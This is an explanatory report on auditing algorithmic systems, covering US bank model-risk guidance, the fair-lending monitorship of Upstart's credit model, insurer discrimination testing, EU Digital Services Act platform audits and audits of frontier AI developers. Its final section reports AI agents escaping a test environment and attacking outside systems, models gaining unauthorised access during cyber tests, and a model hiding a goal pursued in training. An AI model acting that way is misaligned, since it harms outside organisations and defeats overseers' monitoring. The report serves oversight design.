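The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks may need it if they rely heavily on complex models. The guidance is explicitly non-binding. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Supervisory guidance never had the force of law, but without the threat of criticism, reluctant banks have much less reason to follow it.

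The agencies also relaxed some details. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year and said that validators should generally have no stake in the outcome. Under SR 26-2, the timing varies with the model, and the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its staff. The new definition of a model also leaves out fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. For example, a rule on a lender's website that turns away everyone below a minimum income is not a model, even though it may reject more people than the lender's model does.

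The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks. The agencies called them "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to decide on suitable controls. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of both.

By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining banks' AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and most of those banks have far less than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's (2026)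 framework for federal examiners, which uses the administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence", covers agentic systems, credit decisions, vendors and independent challenge.

These documents set out what examiners should ask, but may not give them much leverage over a bank whose answers are poor. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

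In Britain, by contrast, the Bank of England's model risk principles, in force since May 2024, cover models with qualitative inputs and outputs, including software that writes text. Each bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. But the principles apply mainly to banks that use their own models to calculate capital, and the validators there are usually employees too.

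### Models that banks buy

A bank that buys a model may never see its code, training data or method. US agencies still expect the bank to understand how the model works and to have someone inside or outside the bank validate it. The bank can run its own past applicants through the model and compare their scores with their repayment records. It can also build a simpler model and investigate the cases where the two disagree. If doubts remain, it can add a safety margin, called an overlay, for example by raising every predicted default rate by one percentage point.

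Vendors also supply evidence. Upstart (2024), whose model many banks use to make personal loans, told the US Treasury that it gives partner banks regular independent validations to review and access to loan data. Such a validation has the same weakness as any audit the seller arranges. Its results may also apply better to the average bank's borrowers than to a particular bank's. Epic's sepsis model similarly needed different thresholds in different hospitals.

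In outcomes analysis, a model can look better or worse depending on which forecast the actual results are compared with. Upstart reported that losses on five pools of loans were on average 48 per cent lower than the rating agency Kroll had predicted. Compared with Upstart's own forecasts, losses ranged from about 35 per cent higher, for the earliest pool, to about 17 per cent lower, for the most recent. The second comparison is the relevant one for a bank that relies on Upstart's forecasts.

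### The dispute over Upstart's model

Upstart also agreed to one of the most detailed outside audits of a working credit model. The law firm Relman Colfax carried it out and published four reports, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. The first (2021) explains how the audit came about.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a black-box test of Upstart's loan pricing. It had requested quotes on Upstart's website for a $30,000 loan to a hypothetical 24-year-old New Yorker, changing only the university. A graduate of New York University would have paid $3,499 less over the life of the loan than a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university. Upstart replied that about half of the price differences came from changes to its model and to the credit report behind the quotes during the two and a half months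 of testing. The group disputed this. Outsiders who query a live model cannot stop the company from updating it during the test.

The model did use education data. Upstart had sorted about 2,700 schools into eight bands, mainly by the test scores of incoming students, and more than 95 per cent of historically Black colleges were in the lower half. After criticism from the group, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and several senators, Upstart began grouping schools by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures so that schools where one minority made up at least 80 per cent of students ranked the same, on average, as other schools.

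Upstart and the two advocacy groups then signed a contract, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), with these terms:

- The three parties chose Relman Colfax together, and Upstart could not dismiss the firm without good cause.
- Upstart paid the costs, up to $1.75 million, and the fee could not depend on the findings.
- The monitor, as the reports call the firm and its consultants, had the final say on what the reports said. But the public versions could not include Upstart's specific test results or commercially sensitive information.
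- Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, and the groups promised not to sue. If Upstart refused a recommendation, they could end the agreement and go to court.

The auditee paid for the audit, but its critics helped choose the auditor. That is a better safeguard against leniency than most AI audits have. The restriction on publishing results was a more serious weakness than the auditee paying.

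### What the monitor could see

Relman Colfax's second report on Upstart (2021) describes an arrangement between black-box and white-box access. The monitor received borrower data and a list of the model's variables, and experimented on a facsimile of the model. Promising changes then went through a second round of training in Upstart's systems to check that the results held. Upstart did not have to reveal source code or details of its algorithm beyond what the monitor considered necessary. In the tests for racial proxies, the monitor saw generic labels in place of some variables' real names.

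The monitor could follow an application through three stages. The AI model predicts the risks of default and early repayment. A pricing program converts these into an interest rate. If the rate is higher than every eligible bank's maximum, Upstart rejects the applicant.

Upstart supplied the group labels. It inferred race from surnames and addresses and weighted each person by the probability of belonging to each group. The same method badly understated the racial gap among North Carolina voters, so the disparities at Upstart may have been larger than measured.

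The monitor also excluded applicants who failed every partner bank's minimum requirements. This exclusion could have hidden a disparity, but the mix of groups in early 2021 was very similar with and without those applicants.

### Unequal approvals, but no close proxies

The monitor compared each group's approval rate with a reference group's, for example Black applicants' with non-Hispanic White applicants'. It investigated further if the ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. This threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The monitor argued that a stricter threshold was justified because a lender can adjust and retest an automated model more easily than an employer can change a hiring procedure.

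The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in all three periods examined (the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022). No other tested group's ratio fell below 0.90, and the gaps in interest rates were too small to meet the monitor's threshold. The public reports do not give the ratios, so readers cannot tell whether the ratio for Black applicants was 0.89 or 0.60.

In 2019 the federal consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, reported that Upstart's own results showed "no disparities that require further fair lending analysis" under a confidential compliance plan. But when the monitor applied its thresholds to Upstart's internal figures for early 2021, it found a significant disparity for Black applicants. The two results covered different periods and used different criteria, and outsiders could not examine the compliance plan's criteria.

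In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart described racial disparities in approvals as an industry-wide challenge. The monitor agreed that they are common in credit models and said they do not by themselves prove a violation of the law.

The monitor also looked for close proxies, variables that help a model mainly because they reveal membership of a protected group. Using one is legally similar to using race itself. The monitor tried to predict race from Upstart's variables, which should have been easy if they included close proxies for race. It measured success with the F1 score, which equals 1 only if a predictor identifies every member of a group and no one else. Random guessing in proportion to each group's size scored 0.434. Two models that used all of Upstart's variables scored only 0.495 and 0.480, and no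 single variable stood out as a predictor of race.

This is good evidence that no individual variable was a proxy for race. But the model combines variables internally in ways the monitor could not test, and those combinations could still have acted as a proxy. The race labels were also estimates, and errors in them would make race look harder to predict than it was.

Later tests found no close proxies for sex. Some variables helped predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that this was the main reason they improved the model. Upstart agreed to limit some of them further. A lender can do this by treating every account older than ten years as ten years old.

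### The search for a fairer model

A model without proxies can still have a disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice harms one group disproportionately. The monitor applied the traditional legal test, which asks three things:

1. Does the model cause a disproportionate harm to a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. Could a less discriminatory alternative serve that need?

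The monitor had found a disparity and assumed that predicting repayment was a legitimate need, so it looked for alternative models. Its software tried many combinations of Upstart's variables, adjusted the training settings, retrained the model and measured accuracy and approval ratios. The monitor would not recommend a model that created a significant new disparity for another group.

Relman Colfax's third report (2022) focuses on two candidates. Upstart measured accuracy with an error score, where lower is better.

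| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | Better still, with every tested group at 0.90 or above |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicted every risk correctly. The monitor knew this assumption was false and found signs that the model overpredicted defaults. Upstart itself would have earned more under either alternative because it collects a fee for each loan.

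The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its own model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor could only recommend using the same method on the new one. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), the safeguards for confidential information made the tests much slower than similar tests inside a company. The schedule in the first report called for eight reports by October 2023. Relman Colfax published four, the last in March 2024.

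### How much accuracy a fairer model may lose

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. It refused to accept the monitor's rule for deciding when a fairer model is accurate enough.

The disagreement comes from how Upstart estimates error. It divides past loans into equal parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Some parts are harder to predict than others, so the average score is uncertain. The monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points for an average over five parts, which means a fresh set of similar loans would give an average within 10 points of the original about 68 per cent of the time.

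The example below uses invented scores for each part, chosen to match that standard error and Model 2's loss of 4.8 points.

| Part tested | Existing model's error | Fairer model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| B | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| C | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| D | 510 | 514 | 4 |
| E | 530 | 536 | 6 |
| **Average** | **500** | **504.8** | **4.8** |

In each column, the standard error of the average is

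standard error = standard deviation of the five numbers / √5

For the existing model, this is 22.4 / 2.24, or 10. For the differences, it is 0.84 / 2.24, or about 0.37.

The fairer model is acceptable under the monitor's rule because its average of 504.8 is within 10 points of 500, a range of performance Upstart implicitly accepted when it chose to use the existing model. The fairer model fails under Upstart's approach because it did worse on every part, and the average difference is 13 times its standard error, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

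Upstart's calculation is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, because a difficult set of loans raises both models' errors and subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared noise. The monitor's rule also gets stricter with more testing, even if nothing about the business has changed. The monitor estimated that using at least 15 comparisons, as Upstart did in its own tests, would reduce the range to about 5 points, and Model 2 would then pass by only 0.2.

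But a real difference can be too small to matter, and the legal test was whether the alternative would reasonably serve the lender's needs. The monitor had some evidence that it would. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. In a separate experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same years as its training data but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. That experiment is weak evidence because it used a simplified model and information from later loans had influenced the choice of variables.

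Upstart argued that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy and that a 3.6 per cent fall in their profits could drive some of them away. It also typically wanted an improvement of at least one point before updating its model, so 4.8 points was not trivial by its usual standards.

Still, the monitor was right that requiring equal accuracy would make most searches for fairer models fail. Developers tune a model to maximize its score on their chosen measure, so an alternative will usually score slightly worse. A lender could search before every update and never adopt a fairer model, and Relman Colfax warned that such testing could become "window-dressing".

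A better rule would set in advance how much accuracy a lender can give up for a fairer model, based on the loss it tolerates elsewhere. Some lenders let an accuracy measure worsen by 5 per cent before they rebuild a model, and accept the same loss for a fairer one. The limit then does not depend on the number of tests, though a lender could still set it low to avoid adopting a fairer model.

Upstart now tests for disparities before each update and looks for alternatives when a ratio is below 0.90. It said its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not check this claim, as the parties acknowledged in Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*. The agreement let the monitor decide what to report, but if there was a refusal, the only remedy was for the advocacy groups to withdraw and sue.

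### Where disparate-impact law stands

Federal regulators have since largely abandoned disparate impact, the legal theory behind the monitor's search. An executive order in April 2025 made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for agencies, and that July the OCC stopped examining banks for it. In November 2025 the CFPB moved to remove disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2026 the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which the monitor had cited to support replacing a variable with a less discriminatory one that predicts comparably well.

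Borrowers and states can still bring some cases. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. It has not decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law for personal loans like Upstart's, also allows them, and courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading of that act. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Among other things, the state alleged that a model Earnest used disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by considering default rates at applicants' colleges.

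Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so lenders still have a strong reason to test for close proxies for protected traits. Their legal reason to adopt a fairer model now depends much more on the type of loan and the state.

### Testing rules for insurers

Insurers can legally charge different prices to people with different risks, but state laws prohibit "unfair" discrimination. An auditor therefore needs a rule for telling an unfair difference from a justified one.

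A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. Such data can include credit histories and shopping habits. Under the state's Regulation 10-1-1, insurers must keep an inventory of these data and models, document how they test for unfair discrimination, and report to the state each year. The rule first covered life insurers and has applied to car and health insurers since October 2025. Insurers do the testing themselves, so this is another first-party audit overseen by a regulator.

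In September 2023, Colorado published a much more specific draft testing rule for life insurers. Insurers would infer applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums across racial groups. If approval rates differed by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to test which variables contributed to the gap. For example, if an insurer approved 90 per cent of White applicants and 84 per cent of Black applicants, the six-point gap would trigger more tests if it was statistically significant. The ratio of the two rates, 0.93, would still satisfy both the four-fifths rule and the stricter threshold in the Upstart audit.

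New York's financial regulator told insurers in July 2024 to follow steps much like the Upstart monitor's. An insurer that finds a disproportionate effect should look for a legitimate explanation, then search for a less discriminatory variable or method. The guidance doesn't specify how much accuracy the insurer may lose by switching to the alternative, either.

The national association of state insurance regulators, the NAIC, has developed an AI evaluation tool for examiners, and twelve states planned to pilot it in 2026. It covers how widely an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems pose high risks and what data they rely on. The insurer answers these questions about itself. An examiner who doubts that a pricing model is fair would still have to request the test results, or the customer records needed to repeat the test.

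## Online platforms: yearly audits under EU law

The auditors of the largest online platforms have a legal right to almost anything they need, whereas an insurance examiner has to ask for a company's test results. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online services deal with illegal content and other harms, requires these platforms to commission an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report. The European Commission enforces the duties that the auditors check and has investigated several of the same companies, so outsiders can compare some of the auditors' conclusions with a regulator's.

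### What the law requires

Article 37 of the DSA requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because at least 10 per cent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use them each month. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Auditors check whether these companies meet every duty the DSA places on them. For example, platforms must explain why they remove posts, keep a public archive of advertisements, protect minors and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health.

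*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules for these audits. The company must give the auditor access to all necessary data, including personal data, and to its computer systems, testing environments, staff, premises and subcontractors. It may not interfere with the auditor's choice of tests or samples. The company still chooses and pays the auditor. The DSA bars auditors who sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company, and bans fees that depend on the result.

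Auditors' duty to test algorithms is weaker than their rights of access. They must always test the company's internal controls and analyse whether the company meets each duty, for instance by studying logs and documents. But they must test the algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance or decide that a test is necessary. The rules suggest experiments in simulated environments, data scraping and deliberate attacks.

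For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Each conclusion must rest on reasonable assurance, the level investors expect from company accounts. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance must explain why.

### EY's audit of YouTube

The accounting firm EY audited YouTube for the period from 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, and Google (2024) published a version of the report without confidential details. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), which compares all 19 audits from the first year, says EY found that YouTube fully met 62 requirements and partly met three. Partial compliance counts as negative in EY's report, so those three made the overall opinion negative.

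The table shows how EY checked four of the duties. It draws on extracts in *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) and *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025).

| Duty | What EY reported doing | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Changed the settings and inspected the recommendations before and after | How many accounts EY tried, and how much the recommendations changed |
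| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Validated "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube tells minors from adults | The method and the error rate |
| Don't target ads using sensitive data, such as religion or health | Checked that advertisers can't select such data | Whether advertisers can reach the same people through permitted options |
| Assess systemic risks | Inspected how YouTube scored each risk, and compared the recommender's code and documentation with YouTube's public explanation | Whether YouTube's conclusions about the risks were right |

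The settings check was a real test of the recommender, but EY did not publish a pass mark. Readers therefore can't tell whether EY would have accepted a setting for turning off personalisation that changed only one recommendation in ten.

EY also said it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" because algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits. Holznagel calls this a white flag and argues that such suspicions are a reason to investigate. He is right that a general doubt about algorithms can't excuse an auditor from examining a particular one. EY did, however, test some of YouTube's settings.

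### Marking companies against their own definitions

Many of the DSA's duties are written in vague words, such as "timely". When EY audited Facebook, it used the text of the law verbatim as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where they were available. For example, Facebook defined "timely" handling of users' complaints as 72 hours. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

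Holznagel blames the auditors, since the law requires them to assess compliance with the DSA rather than with a company's interpretation of it. But the European Commission's audit rules are also partly responsible, because they require auditors to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. The rules also allow an auditor who has reservations about a benchmark to conclude that the company complied and add the reservations as comments.

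This approach can miss an obvious question. Campaign groups complained that when Facebook and Instagram users chose a feed without profiling, the setting did not last, but EY did not raise the problem. In September 2026, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's data-protection authorities, said that platforms should honour users' choices and stop profiling them while the option is on. This guidance did not exist when EY did its audit, but EY could still have asked whether a setting that doesn't last gives users a real choice.

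### Different auditors, different readings

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 first-year audits. FTI Consulting audited X, and a smaller firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. Adding up Zornetta's figures for each firm gives these totals:

| Auditor | Audits | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant | Inconclusive | Withheld because of an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
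| EY | 10 | 583 | 33 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
| Deloitte | 4 | 169 | 22 | 22 | 55 | 0 |
| KPMG | 3 | 162 | 38 | 4 | 0 | 25 |
| FTI | 1 | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Holistic AI | 1 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deloitte gave 55 of the 57 inconclusive verdicts, while EY gave none in ten audits. Some of this difference probably reflects the clients, since Booking.com alone accounts for 30 of the inconclusive verdicts. But Deloitte gave inconclusive verdicts on at least three requirements in every audit, which suggests the firms disagree about how much evidence is enough.

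Solarova and colleagues looked more closely at the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY checked the same duty in different ways on different platforms. It compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings, but on Facebook and Instagram it reported only that users could easily find and change the settings. KPMG tried to check whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the audit period and said it couldn't, because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender.

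The auditors also interpreted the advertising rules differently. Platforms may not show profiled ads to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. In auditing Facebook and Instagram, EY relied on the age users had stated, so a 13-year-old who entered an adult's birth year would count as an adult. To check compliance with the ban on targeting by sensitive data, EY relied partly on Meta's contracts, which make advertisers responsible for the data they use. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked ads with forbidden keywords, but this test would not catch an advertiser who reached the same people by other means.

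Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok got worse verdicts where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while EY gave other platforms positive verdicts on evidence that looked no stronger. If that pattern is general, platforms benefit when their auditors are vague about the evidence. However, the comparison covers only four reports, and the confidential versions may describe better tests.

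Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and recording what the platform shows them. Earlier research used this method on TikTok, which tells users why it recommended a video. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only read TikTok's documentation would probably have missed these false explanations.

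Sampling can also mislead. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) points out that a sample of published posts leaves out everything the platform has already removed. Such a sample shows what users still see, but an auditor needs a sample from before moderation to estimate the share of illegal posts that the platform catches.

In the second year, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 per cent and the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent, according to KPMG (2026), which audits some of these platforms. The rest were positive with comments. The figures leave out duties on which auditors gave no conclusion, since they add up to 100 per cent, so the negative share falls when an auditor gives no conclusion instead of a negative one. Overall opinions are little help in comparing platforms, because 19 platforms got a negative one, while Stripchat's was positive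 and Snapchat's was positive with comments (Compact, 2026).

### Silence during investigations

EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, because the Commission was investigating them. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised auditors to give no conclusion in many such cases. It argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

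The argument is weak. Holznagel notes that Article 37 has no exception for duties under investigation, and EY said that Facebook had cooperated fully. Someone else could always hold contrary evidence, even without an investigation. An open investigation is also a good reason for an auditor to have doubts and run more tests.

FTI gave X negative conclusions on systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating them. One reason was that X had not properly assessed how its recommender and advertising affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. AliExpress, the only other platform to change auditors that year, moved from KPMG to FTI, so companies don't always switch to a more cautious firm.

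FTI also rejected its client Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. It rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year running, but Pornhub still refused to introduce the checks (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

### Auditors' conclusions and the Commission's findings

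The Commission can issue a preliminary finding, which the company may contest, and then a final decision of breach. The company can also settle by making binding commitments. Only a final decision can show that the Commission considers an auditor's positive conclusion wrong, and only if both assessed the same duty over roughly the same period.

| Platform and duty | First-year audit | What the Commission did |
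|---|---|---|
| X: researchers' access to public data | FTI: compliant | Found a breach in December 2025 |
| TikTok: advertising archive | KPMG: no conclusion | Accepted binding commitments in December 2025 |
| Facebook and TikTok: researchers' access to public data | EY and KPMG: no conclusion | Issued preliminary findings of a breach in October 2025 |
| AliExpress: systemic risks | KPMG: no conclusion | Fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |

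X is the only case here in which the auditor and the Commission appear to contradict each other. After reviewing X's internal processes, FTI concluded that the company gave researchers the access the law requires. The Commission had reached the opposite preliminary finding in July 2024, a month before FTI finished its report, and later confirmed it in the decision that fined X €120 million for this and other breaches. Both assessed the same duty over overlapping periods, but they relied on different evidence. The Commission objected that X's terms banned researchers from scraping public data and that its application process discouraged them. An auditor who had tried to get the data as a researcher would have encountered both obstacles.

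In the other cases, the auditor made no claim that the Commission could contradict. The same is true of two more recent disputes over TikTok, which Euronews reported in July (*EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults*, 2026) and November (*EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). KPMG had withheld its first-year conclusions on both protecting minors and systemic risks, and its audit also covered an earlier period.

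The Commission is most likely to find breaches of the duties it investigates, but most auditors say nothing about those duties. Their silence therefore removes most of the cases that could show whether their conclusions are reliable. One apparent error by FTI can't show how often auditors are wrong, especially since FTI was the auditor most willing to be tested.

### Data for independent researchers

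Article 40 of the DSA lets outside researchers study the platforms without being hired by them. Boutopoulou (2026) explains in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that such research had become harder. X ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024.

Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, which is the access X failed to give. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to request internal data through a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. A request works as follows:

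1. The researcher applies to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland. The coordinator in the researcher's own country can make an initial assessment.
2. The coordinator vets the researcher, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The data must be necessary for studying systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them.
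3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides.

For example, a researcher might ask TikTok how often its feed shows dieting videos to users aged 13 to 17 compared with adults. The answer would reveal more about the feed's effects than an auditor's check that TikTok had filled in a risk assessment. But it would not establish whether TikTok had broken the law, and the researcher, unlike an auditor, could not demand to interview staff or inspect offices.

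Early assessments of this route are lukewarm. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports on a September keynote by the researcher Katrin Weller, describes the access as helpful but "not a perfect solution". One difficulty is that neither the DSA nor the rules on researcher access define "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this gap by offering predefined, anonymised totals. Totals by age group might be enough to compare how many dieting videos teenagers and adults see, but finding out whether the feed leads individual teenagers from one such video to the next requires the sequence of videos each of them saw.

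## Frontier AI developers: reviewing the company as well as the model

The DSA's auditors examine services that millions of people already use. Frontier AI developers also use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments, and help train and monitor other models. Outside evaluators have seen little of this internal use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most have tested particular versions of a model through a remote connection. These tests show how a model responds to an evaluator's requests, but not which systems the developer lets it access or whether anyone watches what it does there.

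### What a test of the released model misses

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. All of these incidents happened during internal testing, so even a flawless evaluation of the companies' public products would probably have missed the weaknesses that allowed them.

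Anthropic discovered a fourth incident while assembling transcripts for outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed during this work that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of relevant ones. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

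Tests of a finished model can also miss problems that were visible earlier. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that a model may start to pursue a hidden goal during training and then stop showing signs of it. They also cite a case in which Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment (goals or behaviour the developer did not intend) in a version of one model, even though that version was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

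A developer's security matters as much as its models' behaviour, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

Management decisions matter too. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model before its staff use it. To check this, an auditor would need the test records, the date staff first used each model, and interviews with whoever could approve exceptions. The auditor would also need a complete list of models, since developers keep experimental versions, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine how the company uses its computing hardware. If the records don't account for all of that use, the company may have trained a model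 it never mentioned, or may not know what its own staff are doing.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much of the company an audit covers and how much its conclusion depends on the company's own claims. The last column of the table gives their estimates from January 2026, which assume investment in the necessary methods.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible |
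|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Already piloted |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; safety documents, decisions, incidents and computing records; staff in several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
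| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware samples and surprise inspections | Very little, such as the strength of well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

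An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might confirm that the company had run its safety tests as described and followed its own release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor might report that the company had carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. A sample of the records would not be enough to support that claim, because it is about something that didn't happen.

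An AAL-2 audit should catch carelessness, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas it samples. It would probably miss a long-running effort to deceive the auditor. AAL-4 is for situations where nobody can safely assume good faith, such as checking compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year, and someone other than the auditee would have to pay for them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

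A high assurance level means that the auditor is confident in its conclusions, which could be that the company's safeguards are poor. The levels also combine features that may not occur together in practice. A reviewer might spend months inside a company but study only one question, or read its most secret documents but need permission to quote them. A report that stated only its assurance level would leave out these details.

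### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get similar access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. They usually work in the company's offices. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and the company fixed one within a day. METR described another as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence for giving evaluators this kind of access.

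Working on site can also protect the developer, because evaluators use company laptops in supervised rooms and don't need remote login details that someone could steal. But they may overhear conversations about unrelated projects, and employees may informally tell them things that management would rather keep private.

Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices that a developer and its evaluators have to make:

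| Choice | Main options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Any part of the company's risk management | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can reach, and whether models are aligned |
| Sources of evidence | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with further requests granted unless the developer gives a specific reason |
| Length | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
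| Timing | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
| Publication | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, with a narrow redaction right |
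| Escalation of serious concerns | Nobody, a senior safety employee, the board, or government | The safety employee first, then the board, with government added later |

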